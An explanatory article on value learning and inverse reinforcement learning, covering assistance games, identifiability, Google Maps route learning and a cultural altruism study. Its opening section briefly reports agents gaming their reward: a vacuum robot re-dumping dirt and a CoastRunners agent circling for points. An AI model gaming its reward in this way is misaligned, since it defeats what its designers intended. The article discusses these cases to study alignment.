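# Learning human values from demonstration and embodied interaction

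## What it means to learn values from behaviour

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want them to. A value-learning system infers what people value from evidence about them, rather than following goals or rules that a programmer wrote down. The evidence could take many forms, including text, but one long line of research uses behaviour, in which the system watches people act, takes their corrections and works beside them. Researchers call the setting embodied when the learner perceives, moves and acts in a physical or simulated world, often with people in it. The best-known technique in this research is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the goals that would explain an agent's actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated it around 2000.

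Researchers try to learn values from behaviour because people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites a real case in which an agent that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Anyone watching could have seen that this was wrong, but it was hard to say so beforehand.

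People act on their values all day, whether or not they can state them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles for designing machines that learn from this behaviour: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. According to the abstract of Russell's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), machines should be able to learn people's preferences "to the extent that human values are revealed in our behavior". Most of the dispute about value learning is over how much of people's values their behaviour reveals.

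### Four kinds of evidence

A demonstration is a record of a person doing something, from which a machine learns. The usual assumption is that the person did it well. In a correction, the person changes the machine's own attempt, and the machine learns that the changed version is better than the original. Feedback is a judgement on behaviour, such as a score from 1 to 10, a choice between two recorded attempts, or a press of the off switch. In joint action, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, and each can respond to the other.

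Joint action deserves its own place on the list, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. Someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays too long on the hot plate. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making a cup itself, even if the result is undrinkable. None of this fits a method that treats the human as an expert acting alone. In their alternative, which later writers call an assistance game, the human and the machine share the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is.

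An embodied setting adds something different to demonstrations, corrections, feedback and joint action. In a demonstration, the learner can see the surroundings, so it has some idea what else the person could have done. A correction by hand has a direction, a size and a moment. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a push should change a robot's estimate of what the person wants in general, as well as its current movement. Feedback can also be physical. Someone who switches off a moving robot has chosen "stop here" over "carry on", and the robot can compare those two futures directly. In joint action, the learner's own moves create situations that the person has to respond to, which a recording cannot do.

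A learner can also use traces of behaviour it never saw. A neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that somebody lined them up. If a carpet lies on the shortest way through a room and nobody has trodden on it, the people of the house have probably been avoiding it, and a newly delivered robot should too. Jeon and colleagues treat both demonstrations and traces like the untrodden carpet as choices from a set of options. The learner has to work out what the options were and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may guess the options wrong, because nobody shows it the full set. For example, if a person walks around a rug because a child is asleep on it, the robot may wrongly conclude that people avoid the rug itself.

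No single kind of evidence works best everywhere. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose which kind to request, and found that demonstrations were most informative early on, while comparisons were better later, for fine adjustment. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and motorway driving. Judgements about kinds of situation, rather than whole attempts, generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the expert; in others, the results fell well short of training on the true reward. A program generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so the experiment tests how well a machine can use good evidence but doesn't test how good the evidence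 from real people is.

### An errand, in symbols

The field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. To illustrate these terms, suppose a woman in the living room wants the coffee in the kitchen, and a rug lies across the direct path. She can reach the coffee in two moves by crossing the rug, or in three by going around it.

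A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which in this example is where she is standing. An *action* is something she can do in a state, such as stepping onto the rug. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always go round". A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how good it is. In this example, reaching the coffee is worth 10, stepping on the rug is worth −2, and everything else is worth 0. A *discount factor*, written γ and between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, one on the second is multiplied by 0.9, and one on the third by 0.81.

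The value of a route is the sum of its discounted rewards:

- over the rug: −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7
- round the rug: 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

So she goes round the rug. If she were less patient, with γ at 0.5, crossing would have a value of 3 and going round 2.5, so she would cross the rug even though she minds it as much as before.

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. Learning values from behaviour must do the reverse and infer the reward function from what a person does. A robot that sees a person walk round a rug must work out what she cares about, so that it also goes round the rug when carrying her coffee. It does not need to start liking coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the robot's fixed aim should be to maximise the human's reward, while it learns what that reward consists of.

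To reason backwards the robot needs a human model, meaning an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. Perfect rationality is a bad choice, since a single careless step onto the rug would then rule out the truth. Most work uses *noisy rationality* instead, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a person who settles for good enough. If we know only that someone's choices come, on average, within a certain distance of the best, this is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A larger distance means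 a smaller β.

For the patient woman, going round is worth 1.1 more than crossing the rug. At β = 1, the odds in favour of going round are exp(1.1), or about 3 to 1. Suppose the robot also considers a second hypothesis, that she does not mind the rug at all. Crossing it would then be worth 9, and going round 8.1. The table gives the probability that she goes round under each hypothesis, and how many times more likely she is to do so if she minds the rug.

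| β | Goes round, if she minds the rug | Goes round, if she does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 29% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 96% | 6% | 15 |

At β = 0 she acts at random and the robot learns nothing from her, while at β = 3 one trip to the kitchen is almost enough for it to infer her preference. So the same walk can be weak or strong evidence depending on β, which the robot's designers usually have to assume. β is hard to infer from behaviour because the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in value. If she goes round the rug three times in four, she may be careful and mind walking on it slightly, or careless and mind it a lot.

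The formula also assumes that people make mistakes at random, and that a mistake is less likely the more reward it would lose. Errors caused by habit, false beliefs or temptation do not follow this pattern. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### How much there is to learn

The example of the two routes and the rug involves only a few values. Much of the case that the full list is very long comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes a specified outcome happen by resetting time until it does. Its owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the owner's elderly mother is inside. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner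 specifies the goal as a greater distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the goal. If the owner then forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

Each patch prevents one disaster but leaves others possible. The owner cares about the mother's life, her health, her state of mind, the family dog and anyone who might die saving her, and cannot tell in advance which of these the device's plan will affect. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." This is the complexity of value thesis, which holds that human values have many parts and no short description, so leaving one part out can spoil the result.

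The missing value need not seem important. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as qualities whose loss, even individually, would eliminate most of the value of the future. An illustration of this view is a powerful mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't dislike repetition. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.

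One serious reply is that this assumes a single ruler. In the readers' discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter agrees that relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would probably produce a dull universe, but adds that nobody can do so without first gaining and keeping an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Another argues that, among competitors, a creature that keeps doing the same thing has probably got stuck on a second-best solution, so something like boredom might survive because it is useful. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, rating the chance of human-style boredom as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a machine that maximises paperclips. The reply is persuasive as a forecast about a world of many rivals, but it is less reassuring to someone designing a single powerful system, because both sides agree about that case.

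In a May 2024 note at the head of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says the thesis is about how much has to go into a machine's goals. He rejects the reading that machines could never understand human values, since a superintelligence might predict human judgements perfectly well. Read his way, the thesis is an argument against writing values by hand and, on its face, a reason to learn them, because data can be as long as it needs to be. A commenter on Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) considers the instruction "Do what the record of human behaviour shows people to want", which seems to capture all the complexity in a few words. The commenter objects that the full instruction is not short, because people are inconsistent, many goals fit the same actions, and somebody has to specify how to read the record.

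### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much this matters depends on what the learned values are for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes a range in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At one end, an AI learns the smaller aims a person is pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. At the other, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing them after the person's death, perhaps by steps the person would never have taken.

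Shah, who edited the online essay sequence *Value Learning*, draws the distinction slightly differently in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019). Narrow value learning, in this account, produces the behaviour people want within some domain, with no guarantee outside it. Learning what food someone likes is very narrow, while learning their life goals and helping to achieve them is much less so. Shah judges that nearly all research on IRL has aimed at the narrow kind, often simply at imitation.

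Ambitious value learning aims to learn a function that captures what humans care about well enough that a system more capable than people could maximise it and make the world better than people could have made it themselves. This is difficult for two reasons. First, to do better than people, the system must distinguish what they want from the mistakes they make, which requires a correct model of human error. A system that only has to match people does not need this model, because it can copy their mistakes and do no worse than they do. Second, a powerful system will bring about situations that nobody has met before, and Shah notes that people have not yet developed criteria for them.

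Shah allows the ambitious learner unlimited computing power and data, to separate these difficulties from ordinary engineering. The data include the reactions of a person placed in any simulated world with false memories of having lived there. Shah still expects the project to be hard and doubts that it is the right target. A commenter adds that a person given a different past would have different values, so these experiments might not converge on one answer. Shah replies that anyone who takes this problem seriously should doubt every scheme in which an AI maximises a human utility function (a score for outcomes that plays the same role as a reward function), however the AI obtains that function.

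### Two separate questions

That exchange combines two questions that are better kept apart. One is identifiability, or whether unlimited behavioural data of a given kind would single out one reward function. The errand gives reason to doubt that it would, because a woman who crosses the rug may not mind doing so, or may mind but be in a hurry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions will in general fit the same observed behaviour, and that early IRL methods chose among them by a rule of thumb. A proof also shows that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation does not determine their values if the learner does not already know how the person errs.

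The other question is whether a reward function is the right way to describe values at all. In the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one participant describes a program that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No assignment of scores to A, B and C will produce those choices. Another participant answers that an option's score can depend on what else is offered. That works, but it would work for any behaviour, and the scores only restate what the program did.

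Gabriel argues from moral philosophy that an AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because what people choose may differ from what they should choose. Somebody must still decide whose behaviour counts as evidence, and whether to include that of people who are plainly unethical. Researchers have not agreed on what they are looking for either. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow or missing. Some authors equate it with coordinating objective functions, while others describe a broad goal and give little guidance on reaching it.

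Some recent work does not rely on a single reward function. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns to measure how well a situation accords with each of several named values, and separately learns how much weight different agents give to each value. People supply the names of the values beforehand rather than deriving them from the demonstrations.

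## Route choice: recovering preferences from recorded trips

Route choice is one of the easier settings for inferring people's preferences from their behavior. A learning algorithm can use a road map to identify the alternatives a driver turned down, and phones record millions of trips. The records don't include the reason for each choice, however. Drivers trade time against distance, stress, fuel and safety, and few could say at what rate. Researchers have used routes to test inverse reinforcement learning since at least 2008, and Google has now applied the technique to roads worldwide.

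### How the methods developed

The control theorist Rudolf Kálmán raised a version of the problem in 1964. Ng and Russell's founding paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), begins with the strong assumption that the learner knows a person's whole policy and that this policy is optimal for the person's reward function. In every state, the action the person takes must then be worth at least as much as each alternative, counting later rewards. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a reward function fits if it satisfies them all.

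A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action as good as any other. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that Ng and Russell narrowed the choice with two rules of thumb. They looked for the reward function that makes the person's action beat the next-best one by the widest margin, and they penalised large rewards, so that most states end up with none. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds this function efficiently. But the rules only express a preference for simple, clear-cut explanations, and the person's behaviour doesn't show that the true reward function is like that.

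Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled for a weaker aim, which was to perform as well as the demonstrator without necessarily finding the demonstrator's reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. In motorway driving, for instance, the features might record which lane the car is in and how close the nearest car is. For any policy π they compute μ(π), a list of how much of each feature the policy collects on average, with later amounts discounted. The value of the policy is then

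value(π) = w · μ(π)

where w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature's average and adding up the results. A learner whose averages match the demonstrator's therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The algorithm searches for such a match in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature averages.
2. Guess the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
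3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its averages, and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the search ends after a limited number of rounds, and that some mixture of the policies it has found performs almost as well as the demonstrator. They state that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

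Their driving experiment illustrates the difference. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style. Most of the weights made sense. Hitting a car had a weight of −0.08 in the careful style and +0.23 in the style where the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, which meant running into them. The collision weight for that style was about +0.01, which implies a slight preference for collisions, although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them. The algorithm still imitated the style well, but someone who read the weights as the driver's values would be slightly wrong about collisions.

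Matching averages leaves another gap, because many different mixtures of routes can have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by a general principle: take the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to least beyond the averages in the data. This leads to a familiar formula:

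P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

The whole-route model applies noisy rationality to entire routes instead of single actions, which can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that applies noisy rationality at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities can change for the return trip. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

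Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. At least 90% of the distance matched on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. Travel time alone therefore already predicted much of the taxis' routes.

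### The loop on two routes

In Ziebart and colleagues' method, the learner guesses a reward function, works out the behaviour that function would produce, compares that behaviour with the recorded trips and adjusts the guess. A small invented example shows the arithmetic.

Suppose travellers can take a busy road or a quiet route that is 6 minutes longer but avoids 4 km of busy road, and 70% take the quiet route. On another day the quiet route is 12 minutes longer, and 40% take it. The unknowns are how much travellers dislike an extra minute, *a*, and how much they dislike a kilometre of busy road, *b*. The quiet route is better by 4b − 6a on the first day and by 4b − 12a on the second.

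The learner might start by guessing that *a* and *b* are both 0.2. With β at 1, noisy rationality then predicts that 40% of travellers take the quiet route on the first day and 17% on the second. Over both days, the predicted averages are 2.2 extra minutes and 2.9 busy kilometres per traveller, while the real averages are 4.5 minutes and 1.8 km. Travellers accept more delay and travel fewer busy kilometres than the guess implies, so the learner lowers *a* and raises *b*, each in proportion to the corresponding gap. It repeats these steps until the averages match.

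With only two routes there is a shortcut. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of the share who make it divided by the share who do not. Under noisy rationality with β at 1, they equal the difference in value between the two options:

- first day: 4b − 6a = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85
- second day: 4b − 12a = ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 6a ≈ 1.25, so *a* is about 0.21 and *b* about 0.525. A busy kilometre is therefore worth about 2.5 minutes. Any other β would give the same ratio, because β multiplies both costs.

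The second day was essential because the first day alone gives one equation with two unknowns. That equation would fit travellers who do not mind delay at all (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.21) just as well.

### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of loop on a worldwide road network with about 200 million states, each a road segment. They trained on 110 million trips and held out 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. The trips came from people using the app's active navigation mode, and the researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. Each segment's features include its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

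Working out the behaviour that each guess implies takes the most computation, because every destination poses a new planning problem. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions with a separate reward function for each, and merged segments that had only one way out. They also changed the model of how people choose routes. Ziebart and colleagues' formula includes every possible route to the destination, while the new method does this only for the next few steps and assumes the best available route after that. With a horizon of ten steps, the new method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the older one. Barnes and colleagues suggest that real drivers may plan in a similar way, considering everything nearby and approximating the rest.

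Learning a reward function, instead of copying drivers' turns directly, lets Google compute the reward of every road segment once and store it. An ordinary search algorithm can then use the stored rewards to find the best route between any two points.

The main measure of quality counts a route as correct only if it is exactly the one the person drove. The worldwide driving model scored 49.6%, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain often reported beside it is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from a test area of nine cities because the researchers had no worldwide data for those vehicles. The usual summary of a "16 to 24%" gain at a global scale therefore slightly overstates the result.

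Results for driving in the same nine cities show where the improvement came from.

| Reward function | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Separate correction for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network and corrections together | 50.3% |

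The neural network models general preferences, such as how much delay people accept to avoid a certain kind of road. Used alone, it provides less than half of the total gain over the hand-tuned version. The separate corrections make up nearly all of the worldwide model's 360 million parameters and provide most of the gain when used alone.

Many of the largest corrections reflect errors in the map more than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers went through it, so the model learned a large positive correction for that segment. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open where posts blocked the way, and the model learned a strongly negative correction. These corrections improve the directions, but they record facts about the roads that the drivers knew and the map lacked.

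An exact match also doesn't show whether the driver was pleased with the route or would have preferred one they had never heard of. People in navigation mode already see a suggested route, so some matches may come from drivers following the app. The measure leaves out the people who live along the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after carefully cleaning the data, the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

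### What a rational traveller leaves open

Better data and more careful drivers would not remove all of the uncertainty. Even if a traveller always picked the best route, the scale of the rewards would be unknown, because doubling them all would not change any choice. In the two-route example, this traveller might always take the quiet route when it costs 6 minutes and never when it costs 12, which shows only that avoiding a busy kilometre is worth somewhere between 1.5 and 3 minutes. The inconsistent crowd gave an exact figure because the share choosing each route indicates how strong the preference is, but that exactness depends on the noise formula being right.

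A less obvious ambiguity is reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), and change the reward for each move as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose a commuter can take the ring road to work, which takes 18 minutes, or the river road to a bridge (8 minutes) and then the bridge to work (12 minutes). If each minute has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the ring road is better, with a total of −18 against −20. Setting Φ to 5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere changes the reward for driving to the bridge from −8 to −3 and the reward for driving on to work from −12 to −17, so the total is still −20. No record of this commuter's trips could therefore show whether reaching the bridge is a pleasure followed by an unpleasant drive, or neither.

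The difference matters when the roads change. If roadworks divert the river road to a tunnel entrance that is also 12 minutes from work, the commuter will stay on the ring road, because the river road still takes 20 minutes. A learner that has stored the altered rewards will assign the river road a penalty of 3, add 12 for the tunnel, and wrongly predict that the commuter will switch.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much is missing. They assume that the agent follows noisy rationality, and that the learner knows the amount of noise, the discount factor and the effects of every action. They then prove that for any choice of values *v*(*s*) for the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy:

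f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the amount of noise, the inverse of β. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state.

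If every *v* is set to zero, the reward for each action is the log of how often people choose it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this trivial answer fits any behaviour perfectly. It amounts to saying that people like whatever they tend to do, so it does not help predict what they would do on a different set of roads.

Cao and colleagues' remedy is to observe the same preferences in more than one environment. They prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward function, up to a constant added to every reward, if the environments differ sufficiently in the effects of actions or in how heavily the agent discounts the future. For example, if the commuter keeps to the ring road after the river road is diverted, the altered rewards are wrong. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the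 estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards.

Rawat and Rust recount an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot by two methods and then disabled two of its legs. The first method, which mixes up the reward with the way the body moves, failed completely. The second represents the shaping term separately, and it produced a reward that the robot used to learn a new way of crawling. The proof that this separation works requires that the outcome of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the state, and most human choices do not satisfy both conditions.

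The same problem applies to one of the Google Maps findings. Each region's reward function did worse in other regions, and Barnes and colleagues take this as a sign of local preferences. They may be right, but a reward function that reflected local road conditions would also do worse elsewhere.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

So far the traveller has known how long each route takes. Suppose instead that people in the two-route example believe the delays are only two thirds of their true length. They think avoiding the busy road adds 4 minutes on the first day and 8 on the second. The same shares of 70% and 40% then give a penalty of about 0.31 per minute, while the penalty for a busy kilometre stays at 0.525. Avoiding a busy kilometre is now worth about 1.7 extra minutes instead of 2.5.

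Both accounts fit the data perfectly. Data from more days with different delays would not distinguish them either, as long as people kept underestimating delays by a third. Their predictions differ only if people learn the real delay. If a sign showed it, the shares taking the quiet route would stay at 70% and 40% under the first account, but would fall to 56% and 16% under the second. The difference also matters for a navigation app, which should recommend a quiet route that adds 8 minutes and avoids 4 km of busy road if the first account is right, but not if the second is.

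Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s. They call it dynamic discrete choice, which means inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices among a limited set of options. They want to predict how people would react to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust, who compare the two fields, give the example of a model of the Danish car market that economists used to predict the effects of cutting one of the world's highest taxes on new cars.

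The mathematics is almost the same as in IRL. An outer loop adjusts the reward function, and an inner loop solves for the best behaviour. The standard model also uses the noisy-rationality formula for choice probabilities, but economists interpret it differently. They assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that the researcher cannot see some of their reasons. Some of the 30% who took the busy road on the first day may have needed petrol, for example. IRL papers more often treat such choices as noise or error. Which interpretation is right makes no difference to predicting traffic, but it matters for a machine meant to help people get what they want, because the machine should respect a hidden reason and might correct a mistake.

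Rawat and Rust show that a policy supplies far too few numbers to determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together, so economists add assumptions. They usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about the effects of their actions match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust argue that IRL methods that learn straight from recorded behaviour, without modelling the environment, make this assumption implicitly. Researchers also commonly assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story at zero. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions about new situations.

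Researchers can sometimes infer people's beliefs from their choices if the reward is already known. A professional tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further restrictions, they inferred what servers believed about their chances when serving in each direction, and they attribute servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Few everyday choices have such an obvious goal. Rawat and Rust note that there has been little work on telling whether people who choose badly have false beliefs or are unable to find the best option.

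They conclude that predictions about new situations rest on "hard-to-verify assumptions", but they also cite two sets of field experiments in which such predictions were accurate. Researchers fitted a model to the control group alone, then used it to predict how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Its accuracy there is better evidence that it captured people's preferences than a close fit to the choices it was fitted to.

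## A kitchen game: learning altruism from two groups of players

Route records show how people trade off things that matter to themselves, such as time and comfort. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to how much people will give up to help somebody else, which is closer to a moral value. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Earlier psychological research had described Latino culture as more collectivist, so the researchers expected the Latino players to help more. They trained an AI agent on each group's play to see whether it would learn that group's level of helpfulness.

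### The game and the players

Two cooks work in neighbouring kitchens. Each soup takes three onions and earns the cook who delivers it 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can leave an onion on a shared counter, the "cooperation bridge". This saves the other cook the walk but leaves the left-hand cook less time to make soup.

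Participants played on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. The other cook was always a computer program, but participants did not know this. When the program was on the right, it called for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, a random half of the participants played with a program that gave them onions, and the other half played with one that never did.

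In round 1, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White players gave away 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001), but it is small compared with the variation within each group. It is about 0.4 pooled standard deviations, and ethnic group accounts for only about 4% of the variation among players. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The real scores must be more lopsided, because nobody can share fewer than zero onions and both standard deviations are larger than the averages. Many players in both groups probably shared little or nothing, and a minority shared a lot.

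Recent experience also affected sharing. Players who received help in round 2 roughly doubled their sharing in round 3, while those who received none shared about as much as before. The difference between the ethnic groups was statistically significant only in round 1, and Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents on that round alone. Training on the same players' third round would probably have produced different reward functions, although it is very unlikely that the players' values had changed in two minutes.

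### Fitting a reward function to each group

The training data were short recordings that each started when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 recordings, 476 ended on the bridge. Oliveira and colleagues made one set from the Latino players' recordings and one from the White players'. For comparison, they also made a set with only shared onions and a set with only onions that players kept.

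They fitted a reward function to each set with the same loop as in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study, but used a small neural network instead of a list of weights. The network takes 18 numbers as input, which the researchers picked by hand and adjusted based on training results. Most of these describe the cook's position and the direction it is facing. The last four show whether an onion is on the bridge, in the pot, in the cook's hands or in the other cook's hands. Both groups' reward functions gave a high reward for onions in the pot. The Latino group's function gave more reward than the White group's for an onion on the bridge and for the other cook holding an onion.

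To compare the agents, the researchers defined a Sharing Ratio. They took recorded paths that ended in sharing and paths that ended in cooking, calculated the reward at each step on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it along each path:

Sharing Ratio = average reward when sharing ÷ average reward when cooking

For example, averages of 0.4 for sharing and 0.5 for cooking would give a ratio of 0.8. The ratio describes the reward function, not how many onions the agent gives away. Even the agent trained only on kept onions has a ratio above zero, because both kinds of path include steps such as picking up an onion. The four agents ranked as expected, with the Latino-trained agent above the White-trained one and both between the two extremes.

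So IRL detected a difference that the researchers had already found by counting onions. They acknowledge that simple imitation would also have produced agents that matched each group's average behaviour. But they claim a reward function can also guide an agent in situations where there is nothing to imitate, and they tested this in two ways.

### New kitchens and a donation problem

The easier test used six new kitchen layouts and no further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained reward function had the higher Sharing Ratio in all six, which is some evidence that the difference did not depend on positions in the original kitchen. However, Oliveira and colleagues report no human play in the new kitchens, so it is unknown whether Latino and White players would share there as the reward functions imply.

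The harder test, "keep or donate", involves money instead of a kitchen. The AI agent starts with 5 units and another agent starts with 2. At every step each loses 1 unit, or occasionally 2. Every 6 to 10 steps the AI agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units, and the other receives only 2. At each step the AI agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. Its income averages about 1.25 units a step and its expenses average 1.2, so it has little to spare. Without help, the other agent soon runs out of money.

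The reward function from the game covers onions but not money, so the researchers linked the two by hand. They treated "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource". They kept the game's rewards and added a penalty for running out of money.

| Agent trained on | Reward for having money | Reward for the other having money |
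|---|---|---|
| Kept onions only | 1 | 0 |
| White players | 1 | 0.08 |
| Latino players | 1 | 0.27 |
| Shared onions only | 1 | 1 |

Each agent then learned a policy by trial and error. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one, and both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other player had run out. The Latino-trained agent still donated more often when the researchers changed the length of the game and the size of the expenses.

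This is weaker evidence than it looks, because once the researchers had made the link, the two agents differed only in one number, 0.27 or 0.08. Raising the reward for something can never make the best policy obtain less of it over time, so the agent with 0.27 was bound to keep the other player supplied with money at least as well as the agent with 0.08. The simulation shows how big the difference is, but its direction already followed from the numbers in the table.

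The link itself is also open to question. The game had a feature for the cook holding an onion, which seems closer to having money than an onion in the pot does. Using that feature could have given different numbers. The reward for the other cook holding an onion is also hard to interpret. Each recording stops when the player puts the onion down, before the other cook can pick it up, so this reward cannot come directly from the player seeing the other cook receive that onion. Oliveira and colleagues say that hand-made features can introduce bias, and leave it to future research to learn features that carry over between tasks.

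### Did the agents learn a value?

The published abstract describes the result more modestly than the preprint did. The preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), proposed that an AI should acquire a "community's moral, ethical, and cultural codes" and described IRL as a way to learn a value system. The published abstract says that an agent can acquire "altruistic characteristics reflective of that group's average behavior". In the University of Washington's announcement, however, senior author Rajesh Rao still compares the method to how children absorb values, and suggests that a company could fine-tune its model to a culture's values before releasing it there.

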